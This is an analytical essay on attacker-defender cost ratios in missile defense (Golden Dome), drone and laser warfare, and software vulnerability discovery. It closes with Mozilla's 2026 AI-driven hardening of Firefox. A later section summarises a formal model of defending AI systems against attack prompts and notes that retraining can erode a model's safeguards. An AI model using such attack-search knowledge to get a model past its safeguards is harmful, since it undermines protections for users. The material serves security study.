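Cost-exchange ratios are most extreme in space. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Each interceptor would ram an intercontinental missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines burn. After that, the missile can release several warheads along with decoys, leaving the defender with many more objects to find and hit.

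Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth as it turns beneath them, so at any moment nearly all of a constellation is away from North Korea. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines a space-based interceptor that could reach a missile about 1,000 kilometers away in the time available. A circle of that radius covers less than 1% of the area the satellites would fly over. The report estimates that the United States would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to always have one close enough to a single North Korean Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuel missile.

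If North Korea launches several missiles together, the defender needs an interceptor for each one during the same few minutes, and satellites on the other side of the world are too far away to help. The constellation therefore has to grow in proportion to the salvo. Defending against four missiles requires about 1,600 interceptors, and defending against ten requires about 4,000.

| Missiles launched together | Liquid fuel, no time to decide | Liquid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | Solid fuel, no time to decide | Solid fuel, 30 seconds to decide |
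|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The numbers for solid-fuel missiles are higher because their engines burn for a shorter time. An interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 from the moment the defender can fire, but only about 120 to reach the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. The area an interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of its range, so it is about 70% smaller against the Hwasong-18, and smaller still after allowing for the time the interceptor takes to accelerate. All these estimates assume that every interceptor works and that Alaska and some northern cities are left undefended.

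Satellite-based interceptors are least able to stop missiles launched close together in time and from one small area. The satellites' motion brings new interceptors into range after about 200 seconds, so the defense can treat more widely spaced launches as a series of single ones. Missiles launched from countries far apart also face interceptors from different parts of the constellation.

Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller were much more optimistic in 1990, arguing that orbital interceptors would be cost-effective against Soviet SS-18 missiles. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), Stein, Lewis and Lair attribute part of the difference to how long the defense has to intercept a missile. Canavan and Teller assumed about 600 seconds, including the time the missile spends releasing warheads. Stein and colleagues estimate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds, and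 that a late interception would come after the missile had released most of its ten warheads.

In their own model, a constellation with two interceptors for each of 34 Russian Sarmat missiles, the successor to the SS-18, would initially cost only about $4 billion. But that assumes interceptors can strike up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads could have escaped. Defending against only four missiles with a hypothetical 100-second burn would take more than 5,000 interceptors in the same model.

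### What Golden Dome might cost

The American Physical Society estimated that a constellation of 400 interceptors would initially cost $8 billion to $13 billion. A constellation of 5,500, enough to counter a salvo of ten liquid-fuel missiles if the defender has 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. Adding one missile to the salvo would cost the attacker about $20 million, based on the price of the US Minuteman III, and the defender about 1,000 times as much.

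The best reason to doubt these figures is that launch prices have dropped by a factor of 20. But the satellites would have to become much cheaper too, and the physicists knew of no US military program that had achieved such savings across a whole system. Even if everything cost a tenth as much, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1.

Stein and colleagues also expect about a fifth of a constellation to fall out of orbit or fail each year, so 20 years of replacements would cost about four times as much as the original purchase. An adversary could also shoot at the satellites. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favor of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors in orbit, though the weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive.

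The newest official estimate, in the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), is that a system with roughly the capabilities in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for 60% of that. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the plan includes 7,800 of them, which could engage only ten targets at once. That is 780 interceptors per target, between the physicists' figures for liquid-fuel and solid-fuel missiles.

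The 20-year cost would drop to $448 billion without the space layer (Defense One, 2026). The space layer therefore costs about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at the same time. Adding the capacity to engage an eleventh missile would probably cost less than this average because the government would already have paid for development, but it would still require hundreds more satellites.

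General Michael Guetlein, who heads the program, disputes such estimates, arguing that outside groups take the cost of older systems and multiply it (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). Trump put the price at $175 billion in 2025, but much of the design is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the real plan is cheaper than they estimate. Guetlein has also told Congress that space-based interceptors won't go into production if they prove unaffordable. In November 2026, a draft spending bill sharply cut the administration's $17 billion request (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

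Supporters' stronger argument, whatever the exact price, is that a terrible cost-exchange ratio may be acceptable if the attacker has only a few missiles and can't easily build more. The United States is far richer than North Korea, and a city is worth much more than $74 billion. Golden Dome's leaders say they will focus first on defending against an attack by an emerging missile power or a strike on US leaders. Lamb and Grego (2026), who also led the American Physical Society study, reply in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that even limited attacks could be large. They write that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles. That is twice as many as the Congressional Budget Office's constellation could engage at once.

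Nobody seriously expects Golden Dome to stop everything Russia or China could launch. The Congressional Budget Office wrote that its version of the system would not be "an impenetrable shield", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Russia and China can add missiles in response to the defense, so the cost ratio matters a great deal.

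### Could drones fill the gaps?

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation was more plausible against drones. An interceptor missile flies past a point once, but a defensive drone could hover near the target, coordinate its position with others and attack several intruders in turn. A large enough swarm might cover every approach. In that case growth would eventually help the defender, though they considered this far from certain. They were writing in 2019, when this form of attack was still speculative.

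A defense that covers every approach may still be overwhelmed at one of them. Suppose 300 defensive drones surround a target, ten in each of 30 sectors, and each can destroy three attackers. If 300 attackers arrive evenly from all directions, the defenders can stop them all. If all 300 come through one sector, the ten drones there stop 30 and the other 270 get past, unless defenders from other sectors arrive in time. If all the defenders could reach that sector in time, they could destroy up to 900 attackers. The outcome depends on how quickly the defenders can gather and how tightly the attackers can bunch together, much as holding a front line depends on how quickly reserves can reach a concentrated attack.

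The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have not tested this idea directly. Russia mostly sends Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed one-way attack drones, over long distances toward many different targets. Ukraine jams them, shoots at them with guns, missiles and aircraft, and chases them with small interceptor drones. The salvo formula probably fits this fighting better than the swarm model does, because the defenders pursue individual drones and don't form a wall around one target.

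Ukraine now stops most of Russia's drones. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia launched 6,421 drones at night in November 2026 and Ukraine brought down 5,284 of them, or 82%. Russia launched between 96 and 707 a night. About 44% of the drones had jet engines, which make them faster and harder to shoot down than the usual propeller-driven ones.

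In one week of that month, Ukraine stopped 77% of the jet drones and 91% of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Between September and late November, however, it intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, only 8% of those fired (NV, *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*).

| Attacks on Ukraine in 2026 | Launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
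|---|---|---|---|
| Drones at night, November | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 |
| Jet drones, one week in November | about 1,130 | 77% | 255 |
| Other drones, same week | about 780 | 91% | about 70 |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles, September to late November | about 325 | 8% | about 300 |

The launch totals in the last three rows are calculated from the shares and the other counts. All the numbers come from one side in the war. A drone that Ukraine didn't stop may still have crashed or missed, and some of the drones were cheap decoys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) counts decoys together with propeller-driven Shaheds in its total of 4,455 for October, and lists another 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds.

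A defender that stops a high share of drones can still suffer a lot of damage. Ukraine failed to stop 1,137 drones in November, or about 38 a night. In December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were shooting down 80% of jet drones but called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

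Ukraine's own drone attacks have grown quickly. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) calculates from Russian defense ministry reports that Russia shot down 118 drones a day early in the year and 537 a day in November. The ministry claimed 1,441 on one November night. Since it doesn't publish how many drones Ukraine launched, it is unclear from these figures whether Russia's defenses improved or just had more drones to shoot at.

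Israel has had better results against a single large attack. In April 2024 Iran launched drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at Israel. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) recounts that the size of the attack surprised American planners. The Israeli military counted more than 300 weapons and said that it and its partners had stopped 99% of them. But the drones took hours to arrive, several air forces helped, and Israel didn't have to stop a similar attack the next night.

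This record is more mixed than the simplest claims for attack or defense suggest. Ukraine was still stopping more than four drones in five over a year after The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can't cope* (2025) argued that sheer numbers were overwhelming even advanced defenses. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain that scholars have largely assumed, without testing, that new technologies favor attack. They are right to ask for evidence, but a good interception rate is only part of that evidence, because more drones can get through even if the rate stays the same.

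A test of the effect of scale would compare small and large attacks on the same targets, with defenses that had grown in proportion to the attacks. A constant share of drones stopped would fit the salvo formula. If the share rose until almost nothing got through, the defender might be approaching saturation. Monthly totals can't show which is happening, especially since Russia can choose bad weather for its largest attacks or combine them with missiles.

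### Cheap interceptors and lasers

The main reason to think that defenders can keep up with drones is that some interceptors cost less than the drones they shoot down. Published estimates put a propeller-driven Shahed at roughly $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, so a defender who shoots down a Shahed with a Patriot spends about 100 times as much as the attacker. The simplest Ukrainian interceptor drones, however, cost a few thousand dollars.

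Suppose a Shahed costs $35,000 and an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and works half the time. If each side spends $35 million, the attacker gets 1,000 Shaheds and the defender gets nearly 12 interceptors for each of them. By the salvo formula, only 0.3 Shaheds get through on average. If both sides spend ten times as much, 3 get through. Higher spending by both sides still favors the attacker, but so few Shaheds get through that it hardly matters. If the interceptors cost $3 million each, $35 million would buy about a dozen, and more than 990 Shaheds would get through.

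Cheap interceptors can therefore restore a large advantage to the defender without saturation. Ukraine's actual results are much worse than this example, partly because interceptors also have to be in the right place. Someone has to detect the drone, and a crew has to be within range and reach it in time, often at night. Ukraine has a huge area to cover, so many interceptors will be far from any given attack.

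Production also limits the defense. In July 2025 President Zelensky set a goal of at least 1,000 interceptor drones a day. Russia launched about 214 drones on an average night in November 2026, so meeting that goal would provide nearly five interceptors per drone. If all five could engage and each worked half the time, about 3% of the drones would get through. In fact 18% did, which suggests that supply, coverage or interceptor performance falls well short of those assumptions.

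The attacker can also change weapons. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes 2026 as a year in which Ukraine developed its interceptor drones while Russia escalated with both conventional and jet-powered attack drones. In the late November week, a jet drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through as another drone. Jet drones probably cost Russia more, but the cheap interceptor's advantage over the old Shahed may not carry over to them.

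Lasers could lower the cost of a shot much further. Britain's defense ministry estimates that a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10. A laser doesn't use up missiles, and firing it many times adds little to the cost of building it. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* recommends that Ukraine and its partners deploy lasers and high-powered microwaves faster, along with cheap interceptors and more sensors.

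A laser can still be overwhelmed when many drones arrive together, because it has to destroy them one at a time. Suppose it must hold its beam on each drone for five seconds, and each drone is within range for a minute. If 100 arrive together, it can destroy 12, and the other 88 get through. Stopping all 100 would take nine lasers at that site, while one laser could handle them if they came one at a time over a night. Clouds, fog and smoke also weaken the beam. High-powered microwaves can disable several drones at once, which would help against a tight group, but their range is generally short.

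Israel said in 2025 that its forces had used prototype lasers to shoot down dozens of drones during the previous year's fighting. This is good evidence that lasers work against real targets, but only weak evidence that they could stop 700 drones spread across a country in one night. The defender would need many lasers and enough clear sky to use them.

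## Searching for unknown software flaws

When a developer fixes a software flaw, the fix stops every later attack that depends on that flaw, on every computer that installs it, whereas a defender who shoots down a drone has to be ready to shoot down the next one. An attacker therefore gets the most out of a flaw that the developer doesn't know about. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the developer has had zero days to fix it. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that attacked Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows.

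Attackers and defenders search the same code, so better search tools help both. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled the search as a race in which a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it.

### The race to find the same flaws

Suppose a program contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker who invests A units finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N. A defender who invests D units finds D flaws in the same way and misses the rest. If the two searches are independent, the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender has missed is the same as the share it has missed overall. So

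expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws when both sides invest equally.

| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
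| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The expected number of zero-days follows the same curve as the number of raiders who get past an unfinished wall when they choose their crossing points blindly. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits until the defender has found half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that. The ratio of attacker to defender effort needed for success therefore falls and then rises. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs 1.1 units of effort if the defender invests 1, 2 units if the defender invests 5, and 10 units if the defender invests 9. If the defender invests more than 9, no amount of attacker effort can raise the expected number to one.

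The last column, which assumes that each side finds exactly as many flaws as it has units of effort, looks very different. An attacker who needs only one way in will almost certainly have one until the defender has found nearly every flaw. In a program with 1,000 flaws, an attacker can still expect about ten zero-days after each side has found 990 of them. The turn at the halfway point therefore matters mainly to attackers who want many zero-days, such as an intelligence agency building a stockpile.

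Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed for simplicity that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the race, and that each unit of effort yields as many flaws as the one before. They report that allowing for related discoveries or diminishing returns doesn't change the basic mechanism. Flaws added during the race can change it much more.

### Rescorla's case against searching

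Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody knows how close a defender is to the halfway point. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in the early 2000s, that the number was so large that defenders were barely reducing it.

His argument starts from a cost of defensive search that the race model leaves out. When a developer publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw as well, and many users take months to install the fix. Publishing therefore causes some attacks. It pays off only if an attacker would otherwise have been likely enough to find the flaw and use it secretly:

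chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks.

If secret attacks cost as much as public ones, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 50%. If the chance is only 10%, secret attacks have to cost more than nine times as much as public ones.

Rescorla had no direct measure of rediscovery, so he looked for signs that defenders were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, people should find fewer and fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. He used records from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to examine Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a reliable decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, gave a half-life of about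 2.5 years. He couldn't rule out that there was no decline, in which case the chance of rediscovering a given flaw would be close to zero.

The formula shows why this would make defensive search nearly useless. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100. The attacker can expect 99 zero-days. If the defender alone doubles its effort, the attacker can still expect 98, and if both double, 196. Rescorla's position thus follows from the race model when both sides have found only a tiny share of the flaws, and the disagreement is over how long that situation lasts.

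He acknowledged that he couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, which weakens his evidence. If more people searched a program each year, they might keep finding flaws at a steady rate even as fewer remained. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that flaws are never rediscovered, and suggested that people repeatedly find a few obvious ones while many others stay hidden. He limited his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws, and wrote that research on finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile.

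Other security specialists doubted that discoveries were so unrelated. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Simon (2004) replied that in his long experience, others were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. But in a message that Simon quoted, he asked why obvious errors survive for so long in popular programs if two people checking the same code find the same bugs.

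### How often two people find the same flaw

In the race model, the defender also finds a share D/N of the attacker's flaws, so measuring this overlap would show directly how far along the curve the defender is. The best attempt is a RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). It examines a private group's records of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, from 2002 to 2016 to see which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

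In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years about 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

These numbers aren't fully consistent. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, which is more than expected if only about 6% became public each year. Ablon and Bogart calculated the lifetimes from 127 exploits, while the yearly figure is a median across years that varied a lot. The true rate for a new exploit could easily be above 10% a year.

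Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a different method and found more overlap. They collected more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and counted how many had at least two finders. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Google's Android operating system, though the Android data covered only 2016 and 2017. Their first version, published a few months earlier, had rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers. It relied on labels in Chrome's bug database that marked some reports as duplicates when Google's own testing system had generated them or when one person had reported the same flaw twice.

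Both studies measure something slightly different from what the model needs. Herr and colleagues compared the findings of people who report flaws, most of whom are on the defender's side. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection with public knowledge, which is closer, but a skilled private group may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. In *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, a talk about the study, Ablon said that comparing several private collections would be better. Andy Ozment, whom Herr and colleagues cite, had earlier found a rate of just under 8% using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

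All these figures are below the 50% at which growth starts to help the defender. If they are roughly right, an equal increase in searching by both sides would have given attackers more zero-days up to 2017, so Rescorla was mostly correct about the direction, but wrong if he thought the overlap was negligible. An attacker who plans to use a flaw within three months can almost ignore the risk that someone else will find it, but one who keeps a stockpile for a decade will lose a large part of it.

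Ablon and Bogart point out that a low overlap could mean either that flaws are very common or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are common, both sides could search ten times as hard and the attacker would still have plenty left. If they are rare and well hidden, a defender with much better tools might find nearly all of them.

### Whether code gets safer with age

One way to tell these explanations apart is to track a single body of code over a long period. Ozment and Schechter did this in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a reply to Rescorla. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, reasoning that if it showed no improvement, other systems presumably wouldn't either.

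Researchers traced 140 flaws that people found in one piece of software over 7.5 years and 15 versions, checking the old source code by hand to see when each flaw first appeared. 87 of the flaws were already there when the study began. People found 51 of those old flaws during the first six versions, or about three years, and only 21 during the last six. Statistical tests confirmed that the rate of discovery was falling.

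The improvement was slow. The median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years, and possibly longer because some flaws were still undiscovered. This is close to the 2.5-year half-life that Rescorla considered the most generous reading of his own data. Ozment and Schechter had better data to show that the decline was real, but it came from one unusually careful project. Like Rescorla, they couldn't measure the effort spent searching, so discoveries may have declined because fewer people were looking at the old code.

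Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. This is evidence against the supply of flaws being effectively endless, at least in code that many people examine and few change.

### When both sides use the same tools

The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a program that millions of websites use for encryption, went unnoticed for just over two years. Then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. Such coincidences would be very rare if people searched at random.

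The defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws, because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day. Suppose each side finds five of the flaws in the earlier ten-flaw program. If the searches are independent, the attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days. If both sides instead use a tool that finds the same three flaws, each finds only two more by chance among the other seven. The defender misses five of those seven, so the attacker can expect 2 × 5/7, or about 1.4 zero-days. If the tool finds all five flaws for both sides, the attacker has no zero-days.

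Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimized tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than people who search in their own ways, so they considered the short-term effect of automation unclear. More searching helps the attacker while most flaws are still unknown, but more overlap helps the defender, and the second effect could cancel the first. The rediscovery studies date from 2017 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about AI tools. Running several current AI systems on the same code and comparing what they find would be more informative.

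Defenders have some reasons not to count on overlap. It only helps those who run the tool too and fix what it finds before an attacker gets in. An attacker can also deliberately search where the common tools are weak. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing, which automatically tests a program by feeding it unusual inputs, often finds different flaws than people find by reading code. If the attacker in the example avoids everything the defender finds, all five of its flaws are zero-days, twice as many as with independent searches.

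In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This could mean people tend to look for the same things at the same time, but people also stop reporting a flaw once there is a fix, which would produce the same pattern.

### New code brings new flaws

In the race model, the race ends when the defender has found all N flaws, but in practice developers keep adding code. In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 flaws entered with versions released after the study began. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than earlier developers did.

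Suppose g new flaws arrive in each period, and the defender then finds and fixes a share d of all those outstanding. If R flaws were left over from the previous period, then R + g are outstanding, and (1 − d)(R + g) remain after the search. The number settles down when this equals R, which gives

flaws that remain = g(1 − d)/d.

If 20 new flaws appear each period, a defender who finds half of the outstanding flaws each time will, in the long run, have 20 left after each search. One who finds 90% will have about 2 left. The share found less than doubles, but the remainder falls by a factor of nine because the defender catches more of the new flaws and carries over fewer old ones.

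The attacker also searches for flaws. The last column below assumes that the attacker is as likely as the defender to find any given flaw in each period, and that it remembers what it has found.

| Share the defender finds each period | Flaws that remain | Of these, known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 95 |
| 50% | 20 | 13 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this long-run version, better search on both sides helps the defender at every level in the table, with no early stage in which growth helps the attacker. When both sides find only 10% of flaws per period, a flaw stays open for about ten periods on average, which gives the attacker a long time to find it. The early stage returns if developers replace code quickly. If they replaced the whole program every period, the attacker would have 1.8 zero-days at 10%, 5 at 50% and 1.8 at 90%, as in the original formula with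 20 flaws.

This is a more hopeful result for defenders than the original race, but it depends on every flaw being equally easy to find. If some are much harder than the rest, the defender may find 90% of the easy ones each period while the hard ones accumulate. The result also depends on the number of new flaws per period staying fixed. If developers use AI to write ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, 200 new flaws arrive per period. A defender who finds 90% of all the flaws present each period then ends up with about 22 left, and would have to find 99% to get back to about two.

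### Whether the search can ever be finished

Garfinkel and Dafoe's general argument requires saturation, which here means the defender has found and fixed every flaw. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves when this will happen. Majumdar and Chavan studied AI systems, where an attack may be a prompt that gets a model to misbehave, but the mathematics applies to any list of possible attacks.

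Their first theorem covers a finite list of N attacks. It assumes that in every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery. It also assumes that the defender repairs whatever it discovers by the next round, and that later updates never undo a repair. An attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over all the attacks gives

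chance that any attack still works after t rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

This goes to zero as t grows, so the defender is certain to finish eventually. If there are 1,000 attacks and the defender has a 10% chance per round of finding each one, 110 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none are left to find. With a million attacks, it takes 175 rounds. The time grows only with the logarithm of N, as does the number of interceptors per missile that a defender needs against a growing salvo.

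However, ε usually gets smaller as the list of attacks gets longer. If each round tests one attack at random from a list of 1,000, finding them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average, and most of those rounds are spent on the last few. The search is much shorter if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten equal families, the average drops to about 29 rounds.

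Testers also have to keep looking. They will eventually find an attack even if their chance of finding it shrinks each round, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If the chance is one half in the first round and then halves every round, there is about a 29% chance that nobody ever finds the attack.

The second theorem covers a list of attacks that keeps growing, for example because a model accepts longer inputs, which allow attacks that didn't fit before. If each attack still has its own lasting chance of discovery, and the same assumptions about repairs hold, the defender will eventually stop every attack, but there may never be a day when it has stopped them all. For example, if one new flaw appears every month and the developer always fixes it a month later, no flaw lasts more than a month, but an attacker can always find one open.

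The growing list is the more realistic case for ordinary software, except perhaps for small programs that nobody changes. The defender then can't reach strict saturation but may get close enough. The steady-state formula gives the average number of open flaws, and an average of 0.2 leaves attackers far fewer openings than an average of 180. Even at 0.2, attackers who can wait for an opening will get one from time to time.

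The assumption that repairs last may also not always hold. Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can weaken an AI model's existing protections. In the OpenBSD data, some flaws needed another fix because the first was faulty.

### Fixing a hole or watching it

In every model so far, a defender who finds a flaw can remove it, but in practice the defender can sometimes only monitor it. Ablon and Bogart describe "immortal" flaws in products whose makers no longer issue updates. A hospital that depends on such a product can monitor it for signs of attack, but must keep doing so for as long as it uses the product.

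Better search can help the attacker when the defender has to watch weak points instead of fixing them. Suppose a company has enough staff to watch 20 weak points, and both sides know about the same 20. If better tools then show both sides the same 100 weak points, 80 of them go unwatched, and the attacker gains even though the defender knows just as much. If the company could instead fix ten a week, all 100 would be gone in ten weeks, and the new tools would have made it safer.

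AI might make watching cheaper as well. If the company could watch 100 weak points for what it used to spend on 20, it would be no worse off than before. The outcome then depends on whether the cost of watching weak points falls as fast as the cost of finding them, and on how many of them nobody can fix. Even a flaw with a fix may need watching until people install the fix.

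## Firefox in 2026, from finding flaws to protecting users

Mozilla's Firefox browser has about 200 million users and more than two decades of code, which anyone can read. In 2026 its developers began using AI models that find flaws far more cheaply than people can, and they published detailed counts of what they fixed. Outsiders can therefore follow the defenders' progress almost month by month, but attackers don't publish what they found in the same code.

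### From 20 fixes a month to 423

Mozilla fixed 258 security flaws in Firefox in 2025, about 21 a month and never more than 31. It then fixed 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, more than in all of 2025, according to a Mozilla chart that Willison reproduces in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

The increase began with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Over two weeks, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of bugs that the model had found, and 22 of them were security flaws (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026)). The search covered nearly 6,000 files. Fourteen of the flaws were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025 (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*).

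Mozilla then built its own system around the models to search for flaws. Until a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had mostly been a nuisance to software projects, because anyone could generate a plausible report in seconds and an engineer might need hours to find out it was wrong. Mozilla's system makes the model produce a test that triggers the flaw, so engineers don't have to read reports whose tests don't work.

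In April Mozilla switched to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the source of the monthly chart, explains where the 423 fixes came from.

| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
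| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods inside Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla reports a total of 111 for the three middle rows, split roughly into thirds. The last two rows alone add up to about 78, more than three times the monthly average for 2025, though some of the outside finders probably used AI too.

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that an attacker could take over the computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla bases its ratings on warning signs such as memory errors, usually without checking whether a working attack is possible. A flaw is a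 zero-day only if an attacker knows about it, so an unknown and possibly small number of the 271 were zero-days.

### Mozilla's claim that defenders can win

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150, argues that cheap search will favor defenders in the long run. Until now, automated tools found some kinds of flaw, and only expert researchers could find the rest. An attacker needs just one way in, so it could pay experts to spend months finding one flaw that the defender's tools would miss. Finding every such flaw would have taken a defender far more experts than anyone could hire. Mozilla reports that it has found no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't, so attackers can no longer rely on experts to find kinds of flaw that automated tools miss.

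Mozilla also argues that the number of flaws is finite and expects them to run out, so "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Its engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They don't expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could reason about.

This part of the claim is true, since any fixed program has a finite number of flaws, but Rescorla objected that the number might be too large for the search to make a difference. Two of the newly found flaws were 15 and 20 years old, and both had survived years of fuzzing and expert review. Firefox evidently had a stock of old flaws that earlier methods couldn't find. If most of the 423 were of this sort, the surge should end once the old stock is gone.

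Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, told Wired that automated techniques can now cover "as far as we can tell, the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs", according to TechSpot. But a tool that can recognize every kind of flaw may still miss many individual flaws in millions of lines of code. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws.

The claim also depends on what happens to new code. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that as AI does more of the programming, code could exceed what people can understand, and flaws could multiply at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla plans to have its system scan each change as developers submit it, which could catch many new flaws before they reach users.

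Developers can sometimes improve security without finding each flaw individually. In earlier years, researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by the same general route, so Mozilla changed the design to close the whole route. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the models had tried that route many times and failed. A change like this takes about the same effort however many flaws of that kind remain in the code.

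The security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla, writing in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favors defenders if they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

### What the later numbers count

The figures published since April are easy to misread because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 41 (April) | Entries in Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 150 |
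| 429 (June) | Flaws that Google fixed in Chrome, a record |
| 76 (late September) | Flaws listed for one Firefox release, nearly half of them serious |
| 167 (October 27) | All the flaws fixed in Firefox 159, whoever found them |
| 81 (April to early November) | High-severity Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with its model GPT-6 Cyber |

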